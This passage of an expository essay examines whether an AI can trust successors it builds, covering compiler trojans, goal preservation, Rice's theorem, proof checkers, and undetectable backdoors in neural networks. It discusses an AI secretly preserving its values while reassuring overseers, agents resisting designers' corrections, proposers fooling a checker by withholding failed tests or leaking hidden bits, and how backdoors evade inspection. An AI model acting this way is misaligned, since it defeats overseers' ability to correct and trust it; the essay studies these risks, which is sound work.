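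Deliberately searching for inputs on which the compiled and uncompiled models disagree can work much better than random testing. Chen and colleagues built versions of six models that behaved normally before compilation but responded to a hidden trigger in 100% of cases afterwards. Four detection methods found nothing wrong with the uncompiled models. The researchers also examined 100 of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found inputs for 31 of them where compilation alone changed the answer. These inputs occurred without any tampering, because two answers were nearly tied and rounding changed which one came out ahead.

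Diverse double-compiling would not expose this problem. The compiler's source code includes the instructions for rearranging calculations, so a match would show only that the executable rearranges them as described. A parent would do better to compile its own model, test the compiled version and send that file with its hash. This works only if the new machine has a suitable processor, and the tests will still cover only a sample of inputs.

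### An AI that rebuilds itself

Thompson's argument may apply more directly to an AI that repeatedly builds its own next version. The training data and network design take the place of the source code, the trained model takes the place of the executable, and the current model helps produce the next one.

Suppose an overseer asks such a model which futures it values, gets an alarming answer, and orders a correction in the next version. The model could change the training so that its successor really has different values, or so that the successor keeps the old values, gives a reassuring answer and does the same to its own successor. If only the model understands how the training produces the result, the overseer can't tell which change the model made by questioning the successor, and reading the training data may not help. On a pessimistic view, nobody could fully trust any correction after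 one bad answer.

An AI aware of the danger might rebuild itself from scratch, but this removes a flaw only if the AI avoids the flawed tools. If it discards its weights and trains new ones with the same corrupted software, the new weights will have the same flaw. A lesser problem is that the AI may have little reason to rebuild, since doing so takes computing power away from its task, although nobody can be sure what such a system would care about.

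Another reply is that self-improvement would mostly change the networks and the connections between them, not the software that runs them. The system would then have fewer chances to introduce a flaw into that software, but an existing flaw could survive for years. A more constructive proposal is to build the AI from well-tested modules and prevent its planner from modifying the others. This could limit the damage from a planner with the wrong goal, but it wouldn't reveal that the goal was wrong.

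The comparison with Thompson's compiler is also imperfect. His alteration survives only while it can recognise the source of the next compiler, so a large enough change to that source would end it. A trait in a trained model would have to survive much larger changes between versions, although an AI that understood its successor's design might adapt the trait to fit. The pessimistic argument also assumes that the parent already wants to deceive its overseer. An honest parent is more likely to pass on a flaw by accident, as happened with the instruction to skip security checks in Roesner and Kohno's experiment.

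Developers could make inherited flaws easier to find by keeping an early ancestor and a record of every later step. The makers of the Go programming language build each version of its compiler with an earlier release, so anyone can repeat the chain from an old version written in C, as research!rsc explains. AI developers could similarly try to rebuild a suspect model from its ancestor without the suspect model's help. They would then have to compare the rebuilt model with the suspect one.

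### Comparing two training runs

Diverse double-compiling works because the source determines exactly what a correct compiler produces from a given input. The second compiler's choice of instructions affects X, but not X's output, Y. Training code and data don't determine a model's weights this exactly. A training run usually starts from random weights and takes its examples in random order, so two uncorrupted runs with different random numbers end with different weights. A mismatch between the models' hashes therefore wouldn't show the parent that either run was corrupted.

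If the parent fixes the conditions as tightly as it would to compare a copy's outputs with its own, a second training run should produce identical weights, but it would also repeat any flaw in the data or tools. If the parent switches to different software or a different processor to avoid this, rounding differences build up during training and the weights no longer match. The parent therefore usually has to choose between an independent tool and an exact comparison, whereas someone checking a compiler can have both.

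The parent can still compare how the two models behave, but they would have to agree in every situation they might meet, whereas diverse double-compiling only requires the compilers to agree on one known task. Even for ordinary programs, no general procedure can decide whether two executables always behave alike.

Agreement between the models may also be less informative than it looks. Wheeler's dissertation discusses an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave different programmers the same specification and tested their programs on a million inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than independent errors would explain. Wheeler argues that this hardly matters for his method, because two compilers are extremely unlikely to acquire the same self-reproducing alteration by accident. His argument is weaker for models, because two models trained on the same data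 could easily acquire the same unwanted behavior by accident.

If two models give the same answers on 10,000 random inputs, the parent can be about 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than 3 in 10,000 inputs of that kind. This test would probably miss a flaw as selective as the one in Thompson's compiler, which mistranslated only two programs.

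## Whether a copied program keeps the same goal

When a parent has compared the files, checked its tools as far as it can, and found the copy's program identical to its own, the copy often has the same goal. Whether it does depends on what the goal refers to and how the rest of the program uses it. This section first considers why an agent would want its successors to share its goal.

### Why an agent would protect its goal

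Omohundro argued in 2008 that an agent judges a proposed change to its goal by the goal it has now. He imagines a book-loving agent that follows an arsonist's suggestion and acquires the goal of burning books. After the change, the agent would rank a burnt library highly. But it has to decide before the change, when it ranks that future very low, so it should refuse. This reasoning doesn't require the agent to be attached to itself or dislike change. It also applies to a separate successor, since a parent that wants 2 and 6 in the registers can usually expect that goal to be better served by a successor that wants them there too.

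An agent's future versions will probably modify themselves too, and they can serve its present goal only if they can tell what that goal is. Omohundro therefore expects an agent whose goal is only implicit in a complicated algorithm to write the goal out explicitly and then protect it.

Omohundro allows three exceptions. First, an agent's utility function might refer to the stored copy of itself, as in "maximise the time for which the stored function has the value zero", and the agent would then do best by overwriting that copy. Second, an agent short of storage might delete parts of the function that it never expects to use. Third, an agent in a conflict might gain by actually changing what it wants. If it adopts a preference for retaliating even when this harms it, and can show others that it has done so, they may leave it alone. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter,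 2018) gives a more cooperative example, in which an agent changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, which makes others more willing to deal with it.

The first two exceptions seem to have little practical importance, but the third could matter. The deterrent works only if the agent really changes what it wants, so an agent that has made itself want to retaliate will still want to after the threat has passed.

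### Three ways of judging a change

Omohundro's argument assumes that the agent foresees what a change will do and judges the result by its current goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out what happens when an agent fails to do one or both.

In their model, an agent and its environment take turns. The agent follows a *policy*, a rule that picks an action from everything that has happened so far. As in Ring and Orseau's model, each action also determines what the agent will be at the next step, here by setting its policy or utility function. A utility function *u* scores each step between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes each step count for γ times as much as the one before, so the highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ).

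Let *h* be the history so far, *a* the action, and *h′* the history after the environment has responded. E stands for the average over possible responses, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. V^π(*h′*) is the value of everything after that if policy π makes the choices. The three kinds of agent value an action as follows:

- Hedonistic: Q(*h*, *a*) = E[u_next(*h′*) + γV^π(*h′*)]. The agent scores each step with whatever utility function it will have by then.
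- Ignorant: Q(*h*, *a*) = E[u_now(*h′*) + γV^π(*h′*)]. The agent scores every step with its present function, and it assumes that its present policy will go on making the choices, whatever modification it has just made.
- Realistic: Q(*h*, *a*) = E[u_now(*h′*) + γV^π_next(*h′*)]. The agent scores every step with its present function and expects the new policy to make the later choices.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. For illustration, suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent expects to score 0.8 per step while it plays properly. After the switch, it would have no reason to play well and would score 0.1 per step by its original function.

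| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of switching | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 1.7 | Keeps it |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the hedonistic agent expects a perfect score of 1 at every step, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing good chess either way. The realistic agent expects 0.8 for the current move and 0.1 for each later step, because the player will no longer be trying, for a total of 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.7.

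The general results follow the same pattern. For a hedonistic agent, always switching to the utility function that returns 1, the highest possible score, is an optimal policy. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to keep receiving that score. An ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself, so it may do so by accident. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that damages its own computer by running into a rock, which counts as self-modification in this model.

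A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy, π₁, makes only harmless modifications. At any later step *t* it may have a different policy, π_t, but Q₁(*h*, π_t(*h*)) = Q₁(*h*, π₁(*h*)), so the new policy's choice is exactly as good as the old one's by the original utility function. The proof goes one step at a time. If a proposed policy would make a worse choice after some observation that the agent considers possible, installing it has a lower expected value than keeping π₁, so a perfect maximiser won't install it. The agent may still accept a faster program that behaves the same way.

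### What the good result assumes

Everitt and colleagues call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological". Most of the difficulty for a real parent is in meeting their assumptions. They assume that the agent knows how each modification will change its later behaviour, which a parent has trouble verifying. They also assume that the agent gets whatever modification it picks, which Ring and Orseau's model does not guarantee.

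Another assumption is *modification-independence*, which means that neither the utility function nor the agent's predictions about its environment may depend on the modifications. This rules out Omohundro's third exception, in which an enemy backs off after reading the agent's new utility function, because the enemy is part of the environment and responds to a modification.

The theorem also covers only the histories that the agent's own choices can lead to. A realistic agent may accept a successor that behaves terribly in a situation the agent would never bring about, which does no harm unless a copying fault or outside interference puts the successor in that situation. The theorem concerns changes to the agent, not to what it observes, so the realistic chess agent keeps its utility function but might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins.

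If a goal survives every modification, so do any flaws it had at the start. A realistic agent judges changes by its present utility function, so it will resist its designers if they try to correct a mistake in that function. If the function is supposed to change as the agent learns, the agent will prefer to become one that has stopped learning.

### Small errors of reasoning

The theorem also requires a perfect maximiser, and no real agent is one. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, replaced it with an *ε-optimiser*, an agent whose choices fall short of the best available by at most ε in expected discounted value. One might hope that an almost perfect agent would make almost harmless modifications. In the worst case, it doesn't. After *t* steps, the expected loss can be as large as

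min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)),

and the second term is everything there is to lose.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.10 at step 23 and its maximum of 10 by step 67. It grows because the agent discounts later losses. At the first step, a loss of 10 at step 67 counts for 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or a little under 0.01, which is within the error the agent is allowed. The agent could therefore install a successor that works well for 66 steps and is useless from then on. For a more patient agent, with γ = 0.99, the limit reaches its maximum at step 918.

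Errors of knowledge, by contrast, cause only a bounded loss. An agent may maximise perfectly but have a utility function that is wrong by up to ε at every step. Tětek and colleagues show that such an agent can never lose more than 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 with the numbers above, however many times it modifies itself. It competently pursues a slightly wrong goal and preserves it. The loss also stays constant across modifications if the agent instead has slightly wrong beliefs or discounts the future slightly too fast.

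So a slightly wrong goal may be less dangerous over many generations than slightly careless reasoning about successors. I would not rely on this too heavily for goals, though, because an error of 0.01 in every situation is very mild compared with a flipped sign in a utility function.

The growth figures for careless reasoning are also worst cases. Tětek and colleagues don't predict that every ε-optimiser will decline this way, and their model leaves out any human who might correct the agent. They also doubt that knowing its own ε would be enough to protect an agent, since its reasoning about the problem would be subject to the same error.

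### "My reward" and "the registers"

In both models, each new program replaces the old one, so only one agent exists at a time. If a parent instead keeps running after it copies itself, some goals do not stay the same.

Suppose there are ten pairs of registers to fill, and a program gets a reward of 20 for each pair it fills correctly. The parent has time to fill six pairs alone. With a copy, the two would fill all ten, five each. If the parent's utility function adds up the value of all correctly filled pairs, the copy raises the total from 120 to 200, and the parent should make it. If the function is "maximise my reward", the copy lowers the parent's reward from 120 to 100. The copy's program contains the same words, but there "my" refers to the copy. Each program could then get more reward by getting rid of the other.

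In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) describes an AI that gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself. If it copies that objective into a more capable AI, the new AI gets credit only for its own paper clips. The first AI has then built a competitor that is better at making them and has a reason to eliminate it.

A goal such as "set the registers to 2 and 6" doesn't mention the agent, so a parent and its copy rank outcomes identically, provided that "the registers" refers to the same two storage cells for both. *Indexicals* are words such as "my", "here" and "now", whose reference depends on who uses them and when. A parent can remove indexicals from its goal before it copies itself. If a parent named A rewrites its goal as "maximise the reward given to program A", the copy will work for A as well. The copy must then be able to identify A, and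 a third program that took over the name could collect the reward.

Salib considers a more thorough remedy, in which both programs optimise one objective function that runs on the same hardware and stores a single value in one place, so their final goals can't differ. But this doesn't work when a parent sends its copy to a distant machine with no communication between them.

Self-modification avoids the problem because "my reward" still refers to the same payments when a new program overwrites the old one and continues to receive them. An agent with a self-referring goal might therefore be willing to rewrite itself but not to copy itself.

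### The same goal with different inputs

Two copies can get in each other's way even if they share a goal that contains no indexicals. Suppose both run at once on the original pair of registers. Each works out that it needs a 2 and a 6, in either order, and uses the time on its own clock to choose the order. The clocks differ slightly, so one copy chooses 2 and then 6, and the other chooses 6 and then 2.

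The first copy writes 2 in the first register. The second copy replaces it with 6 and writes 2 in the second register. Then the first copy finishes its plan by writing 6 in the second register. Both registers now hold 6, so the sum is 12 and the product is 36, which brings a penalty of 1,000. Neither copy made an arithmetic mistake or had a goal that the parent didn't have. If both had received the same clock reading, they would have written the same numbers in the same places and earned the 20.

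Different inputs can do more lasting damage when a program learns its goal. If two copies adjust their utility functions to what their users tell them, they will start with the same function but, with different users, may have opposite ones a year later. A designer can avoid some of this by giving all copies one fixed rule, such as "do what the evidence shows that the original user wants". The copies may still disagree about what that user wants, but each would have a reason to consider the other's evidence.

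### Copying the goal code literally

In the 2013 paper that the register example comes from, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider the obvious suggestion that the parent copy its goal code word for word into every successor and leave the rest of the program free to change. A parent that followed this rule would reject some good successors and accept some bad ones.

A successor might write two numbers only if their sum is 8, their product is 12, and the first is smaller than the second. Its goal code has a requirement that the parent's lacks, but everything it writes would satisfy the parent. Two such successors would also both write 2 and then 6, so they could run side by side without the collision described above. The successor's test doesn't have to match the parent's, as long as any action the successor approves would also pass the parent's test. However, extra requirements can make a successor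 useless. If this one also required both numbers to be odd, it would find no solution and safely leave the registers at 0.

The opposite failure, in which the goal code matches perfectly but the program pursues a different goal, is more serious. Goal code that takes two numbers and returns a score does nothing until another part of the program supplies the numbers and acts on the score. In the parent, that other part predicts what the registers will hold and picks the plan with the highest score. A redesigned successor with the same goal code might instead supply the numbers shown on a display, and could then score just as well by altering the display. Or it might pick the plan with the lowest score.

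Everitt and colleagues' three agents are an example of this. All three can have the same utility function, but the hedonistic agent discards it at the first opportunity and the realistic agent keeps it, because they use it in different formulas.

Locking the goal code against changes doesn't solve the problem either. Omohundro points out that a system that cannot edit its own code might build another program to do the forbidden computation, or add a layer on top of the old code and make its changes there. The locked code would then be intact but no longer control the system's behavior.

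Goal code can have a different effect if the code that reads it changes. An exact copy avoids this problem because it includes both the goal code and everything that reads it. The problem arises when the parent wants a more capable successor, because the parent would improve planning and prediction, which give the goal code its effect.

### When to build nothing

A parent that can't be certain of its successor's goal has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. Let *p* be the chance that the successor sets the registers correctly, and suppose that every failure ends in a wrong setting. The expected utility of building it is

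20*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*) = 1,020*p* − 1,000.

Building nothing is worth 0, so the parent should build a successor only if *p* is above 1,000/1,020, or about 98.04%. At 99%, building one has an expected value of 9.8.

Now suppose the successor can't do the job itself and has to build another agent that can. If each generation has an independent 99% chance of keeping the goal, and a lost goal never comes back, the chance of success falls to 0.99², or 98.01%. The expected utility is then about −0.3, so the parent should decline. But the first successor might go ahead if it assumes that it has kept the goal itself, because it then counts only the risk in building the next agent and calculates an expected gain of 9.8. The parent therefore can't rely on the successor to stop and has to decide at the start whether to build it.

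Longer lines need much better odds. Ten generations break even at about 99.80% each, and a thousand at about 99.998%.

These figures depend on why successors fail and on the payoffs. If the 1% risk comes from a flaw in the parent's method that spoils either every generation or none, the chance of success is still 99% after two generations, and building still has an expected payoff of 9.8. If half of the failures leave the registers alone rather than setting them wrongly, the break-even point drops to 96.15%. If instead doing nothing has a payoff of −100, perhaps because somebody will switch the parent off for being idle, the break-even point drops to 88.24%.

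The parent also has to estimate *p*. If it tests its successors on jobs just like the real one, it needs 152 successes with no failures to be 95% confident that *p* is above 98.04%.

### Whether AIs would avoid improving themselves

Salib thinks that many AIs would decide against building improved versions of themselves, because an improved AI threatens the original for the same reasons that a highly capable AI threatens people. Ability doesn't guarantee any particular goal, almost any goal gives an agent reasons to protect itself and gather resources, and it is hard to give another agent the goal you intend. He is disputing the usual assumption that a capable AI would improve itself as soon as it could, since greater ability helps with almost any goal. In one of his examples, a paper-clip AI builds a stronger AI to collect steel. The new AI starts to take apart the hardware its maker runs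 on, and destroys the maker when it tries to intervene by disabling the new AI.

Salib argues that the outcome depends on the order in which AIs acquire three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the danger of doing so, and making an improved AI share their goals. People of ordinary intelligence can already see the danger but have not worked out how to align AI. He therefore expects AIs of roughly human ability to be in the same position, and predicts that progress would pause there for a time, "at least if AIs have their way". Competition might push AIs to improve themselves even if each would rather not, as it seems to push the companies that build them. Salib responds by citing work in algorithmic game theory which suggests that AIs could cooperate more easily than people.

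In an earlier paper, the economist Joshua Gans used formal models to reach a similar conclusion. He assumed that an AI could improve itself only by building narrower systems that specialise in accumulating power, and that the AI could not solve the alignment problem. Salib considers both assumptions contestable and tries to do without them.

The case is weaker for improvements such as adding memory, moving to faster processors or attaching a better search tool, which an AI could make with little risk to its goal. Salib could reply that these changes are unlikely to transform what an AI can do, and that the changes that would are also the most likely to disturb its goal. But a series of modest improvements might add up to a large one, and might make the AI better at checking the next change.

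An AI might also change itself gradually and keep a backup in case something goes wrong. The backup helps with faults the AI can still recognise as faults. If its goal has drifted, it will use the new goal to decide whether to restore the backup, and by Omohundro's argument it will refuse.

In the break-even calculation, Salib's AI compares a risky successor with carrying on as it is. An AI that expects its developers to replace it, or a rival to overtake it, has a worse alternative, so it could reasonably accept a successor that an AI facing neither threat would turn down. Even if an AI waited until it could build successors safely, they would be safe only for its own goal. If that goal was bad for people, a more capable successor that shared it would be worse for them.

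Salib's argument also requires the AI to understand the danger and have some choice about whether to modify itself. The systems that Pu and colleagues surveyed modify themselves because developers built them to.

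## Why reading or simulating the successor is not enough

A parent agent can try to predict how its successor will behave by reading the successor's program or by running it in a simulation. Both methods have limits, some from logic and others from the number of situations the successor might face, but the logical limits are narrower than people often assume.

### Rice's theorem

Suppose a parent wants a tool that reads any program and reports whether that program would ever write a wrong pair of numbers in the two registers. The tool must always finish and always be right. No such tool can exist, because it could be used to solve the *halting problem*, which is to decide, for every program M and input w, whether M stops when run on w. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

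To see the connection, take any M and w and write a successor with two steps:

1. Run M on w and ignore the result.
2. Write 3 and 4 in the registers.

If M runs forever, the successor never reaches the second step, so it never writes a wrong pair. If M stops, the successor writes 3 and 4, which add up to 7 instead of 8. Anyone who could correctly tell whether the successor ever writes a wrong pair could therefore also tell whether M stops.

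Turing's result rests on self-reference. If a tool could always predict whether a program stops, a programmer could write a program that applies the tool to its own text and then does the opposite of the prediction. Quines show that a program can have its own text.

Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. The function a program computes is the output it gives, if any, for each input. A property of such functions is *non-trivial* if some programs' functions have it and others' do not. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program's function has a given non-trivial property.

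The proof follows the same pattern. Suppose a program that never produces output lacks P, and let *g* be a program that has it. Consider a new program that runs M on w and then does whatever *g* would do with its input. The new program has P exactly when M stops, so a tool that decided P would also decide halting. If the program with no output has P instead, choose a *g* that lacks it and reverse the answers.

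The theorem rules out a single algorithm that gives a correct yes or no about a behavioural property for every program. It doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, so a tool can check whether a program has at most 100 lines or matches another file. It also doesn't rule out a proof that one particular program behaves well, or a tool that sometimes returns "unsure".

### Programs written to be checked

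Engineers get around Rice's theorem by writing programs that are easy to verify. A program-analysis tool either proves that a program meets a specification, finds a counterexample, or reaches no conclusion. If it reaches no conclusion, the parent can discard that design and try another. The parent needs only one good successor that it can verify, and it has no reason to write one that begins by running an arbitrary M.

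Such tools often track only part of the information about a program's state. Suppose both registers start at 0, and a successor only ever adds 2 to a register or replaces a register's number with the product of the two. A tool can track whether each number is even instead of tracking its value. Sums and products of even numbers are even, so both registers will hold even numbers however long the successor runs. This proves that it never writes 3 and 4. But the tool can't distinguish one even number from another, so it returns "unsure" when checking whether the successor ever writes 4 and 4, which have the right sum and the wrong product.

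Verification on an industrial scale is possible but laborious. Intel engineers formally verified the component of the Core i7 processor that carries out its basic operations, and they dropped conventional testing of it. The work took about twenty person-years. Adding two 64-bit numbers alone has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, far too many to test, but a proof can cover them all. However, the engineers had an exact statement of what each operation should do, and they were verifying a design that people had written.

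A parent whose successor is a large trained network lacks both. One common type of automated prover stalls on networks with billions of parameters, according to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025). It is much easier to prove things about the ordinary software around the network, such as which system functions it can call or which files it can change. Those guarantees are useful but fall far short of showing that the successor will act well.

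Researchers disagree about how much these limits matter for an AI that modifies itself. Some people familiar with program analysis argue that the AI could design each change to be easy to check, or accept only changes that come with a proof. It would miss some good changes that it can't prove good, but that seems a tolerable loss. They also point out that people predict their own behaviour reasonably well without having solved the halting problem, and they ask for a concrete example of an AI that these limits would stop.

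The reply concedes the point about Rice's theorem but raises a different problem. The parent may be able to examine its first successor in detail, but that successor will build another, and the millionth may work on principles that the parent doesn't understand. The parent therefore needs a general argument that each generation will build only safe successors. Such an argument relies on the soundness of the proofs that each generation accepts, and Löb's theorem makes that soundness hard to establish. Informal judgement would probably not be reliable enough, either. An AI that makes a billion changes and wants a 99% chance of keeping its goal can accept a risk of only about one in 100 billion per change.

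Rice's theorem is hardly an obstacle to verifying a single change to a program designed to be checked. There is more reason to worry about a long line of successors, but that argument assumes an AI would make very many changes and could not recover from a bad one.

### The Vingean principle

The *Vingean principle*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, requires that a parent be able to trust a successor whose exact actions it can't predict.

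The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, as Arbital's *Deep Blue* recounts. Its programmers could not foresee its move in every position; otherwise they could have played those moves and beaten Kasparov themselves. They decided to run it anyway. According to *Vingean reflection*, knowing how Deep Blue searched through possible moves and replies gave them good reason to believe that it was trying to win and would be effective at it.

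A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asks whether somebody could predict Deep Blue's moves by doing all its calculations on paper. This is possible in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who worked through one position a second without rest would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. The prediction would be correct because the person would have run the program by hand. Similarly, a parent that simulates its successor on the actual job does that job itself in the process.

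A rehearsal also requires the parent to know what the successor will sense. If the successor receives *b* bits of information at each of *t* steps, there are 2^(*bt*) possible input sequences. With one bit per step and 100 steps, that is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ sequences, which would take 40 trillion years to rehearse at a billion per second. Every further bit doubles the number. A single black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels can take about 10²³⁶ forms, so tests can cover only a tiny sample of the possible inputs.

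The parent can still establish general statements about every action the design allows. As Arbital explains, the successor's inputs, internal states and actions then appear only inside quantifiers, which are phrases such as "for every". In symbols, the parent wants to prove

∀*s* ∀*a* (Does(*s*, *a*) → Acceptable(*s*, *a*)).

In words, for every input *s* and every action *a*, if the successor responds to *s* with *a*, then *a* is acceptable in that situation. The parent can prove this without knowing which action goes with which input. For the registers, the successor might end like this:

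```
x, y = search()
if x + y == 8 and x * y == 12:
    write(x, y)
```

The parent can see that this program never writes a wrong pair, whatever `search` does, as long as `search` can't write to the registers itself or change the other lines. The parent doesn't know whether `search` will ever find an answer, but a failed search leaves the registers unchanged and does no harm.

### A proposer and a checker

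The same division can work for much more capable agents. An untrusted *proposer*, which might be an enormous network that nobody understands, suggests an action together with a formal proof that the action meets a stated condition. A small trusted *checker* allows the action only if each line of the proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a checker can be a few hundred lines long, short enough for the parent to read in full. The successor can replace its proposer repeatedly without changing the checker.

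The checker enforces only the stated condition. In the register example, 2 and 6 pass in either order, so a proposer with some other aim could use the order to send an accomplice one bit of information with every pair. The proof may also rest on false premises. A proof that the registers will hold 2 and 6 could assume that no other program is writing to them, which would be false if two copies ran at once.

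A more serious difficulty is that most decisions outside mathematics depend on uncertain evidence. One additional fact can make a probable conclusion improbable, whereas a valid proof stays valid whatever its author left out.

Suppose the checker will approve any successor that passes 152 tests without a failure, the number required in the register example. The proposer runs 170 tests, 18 of which fail, and submits only the 152 successes. Every record is genuine and the checker's arithmetic is correct, but the full results suggest a success rate of about 89%, well short of the break-even point.

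The checker could run these tests itself. But most real decisions depend on far more evidence than a set of tests, and to detect an omission the checker would have to determine what a good reasoner would have considered. That would require a checker nearly as capable as the proposer, which the parent could no longer verify by reading a few hundred lines.

A capable proposer can also exploit the checker's occasional mistakes. If the checker wrongly approves one bad plan in 1,000, a proposer that submits 10,000 different bad plans can expect about ten approvals.

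### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Thompson's altered compiler was hard to detect, but someone with enough patience and a reliable tool for displaying its machine code could have found the extra instructions. Cryptography allows much stronger concealment in trained models.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate but contains a *backdoor* that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by altering it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount. The bank's ability to detect the backdoor depends on whether it can only submit inputs and observe outputs (*black-box* access) or can also read all the weights (*white-box* access).

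The black-box construction works for any model. It uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The company adds a signature check that runs alongside the model and treats part of every input as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's answer. Without the secret key, the bank has no feasible way to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. This guarantee requires only that *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist. But the construction doesn't hide the signature check from someone who reads the model.

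The white-box constructions withstand reading too, but they cover only networks with one hidden layer. In one type, the trainer picks random vectors *g*ᵢ and offsets *b*ᵢ, keeps them fixed, and trains only the output weights *w*ᵢ. For an input *x*, the answer is the sign of

Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ)),

where ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. A dishonest trainer uses the correct algorithm and data but picks the vectors so that, for a secret vector *k*, every ⟨*g*ᵢ, *k*⟩ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign, so the model gives the opposite answer.

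An inspector would have to solve a problem about *lattices* (regular grids of points in many dimensions) to tell these vectors from honestly sampled random ones, and cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve it. A similar construction for another type of network relies on how hard it is to find a faint pattern in a few coordinates of noisy data.

Nobody has proved these assumptions, and cryptographic assumptions sometimes fail. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. If a backdoor relied on a signature scheme that later failed, an inspector might be able to find an input that triggers it, but the next attacker could use a different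 scheme.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that backdoors can also be hidden in deeper networks from an inspector who can read the weights. The networks have a fixed random first layer that compresses *n* numbers into *m*, and later layers that can't stretch or shrink differences too much. The tampered weights follow almost the same probability distribution as honest ones, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. The inspector's advantage over random guessing shrinks roughly in proportion to √(*m*/*n*).

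Unlike the bank's backdoor, this one lets the holder of the key change any input substantially while the output stays nearly the same. Honest networks also contain pairs of very different inputs with nearly the same output, but nobody without a key can feasibly find them. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the earlier lattice-based backdoor: people without the key can fool the model at least as effectively as the person who planted the backdoor.

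None of these constructions directly covers a typical large language model, because its developers train all the layers instead of leaving the first one random. Another construction covers some language models, but it is far too inefficient for practical use and requires even honest models to contain scrambled circuits.

Backdoors that enter through the training data are easier to deal with. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels on examples. The network has to learn the attacker's rule for recognising triggers from those examples, so a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples could learn it the same way. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and was impossible to reconstruct.

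But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and a parent that doesn't suspect a backdoor won't have any. Still, the result suggests that a parent is unlikely to acquire a cryptographically hidden backdoor from bad labels alone. Somebody who controls the weights or the random numbers is a greater threat.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that remove backdoors without detecting them to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. The idea behind these methods comes from older work on programs that correct their own errors.

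The parent in the first section had an addition routine that returned 8 for 3 + 4. It could avoid the fault without locating it by choosing a random number *u* and calculating

(3 + *u*) + (4 − *u*).

With *u* = 2, this becomes 5 + 2, which the routine adds correctly. The method also works when faults are common. If the routine fails on a random 15% of inputs, all three of its calculations are correct about 61% of the time. A majority vote over 101 random choices of *u* then gives the wrong answer at most about 1% of the time.

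This works because addition has a structure that lets the parent replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for models whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain functions with yes-or-no values. Their methods assume only things about the suspect model that the user can check directly, such as its average accuracy. But the correct answers must have the right structure, and there is little reason to think the best action in an arbitrary situation is close to a polynomial.

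Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a game in which an attacker alters a function on one randomly chosen input and leaves it the same almost everywhere else. They show that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn functions of that type from examples. Under a cryptographic assumption, they also show that no efficient defence exists for circuits in general. A parent is therefore best protected when the successor's task is simple, but simple tasks are also the ones for which it least needs a capable successor.

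Some simpler remedies can also fail. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one that gives the same outputs but doesn't change under further training by the standard method, so a little more training may not disrupt a backdoor. Adding random noise to the inputs can neutralise a backdoor, provided the parent knows roughly how large the trigger is, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger trigger.

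Checking the training may be more effective than inspecting the finished successor. If the algorithm is standard, the trainer can supply a proof that it ran the algorithm correctly on the agreed data. The parent must verify this proof, and must also supply the random numbers or verify where they came from, because tampering with them is enough to plant the white-box backdoors. This approach doesn't help much when the parent relies on someone else's expertise to design the training.

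### Whether any general system can be certified

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from Rice's theorem and related results. The paper argues that no algorithm can certify lasting safety in a truly general system, and that only narrow systems, whose behaviour has stopped changing, can be certified this way.

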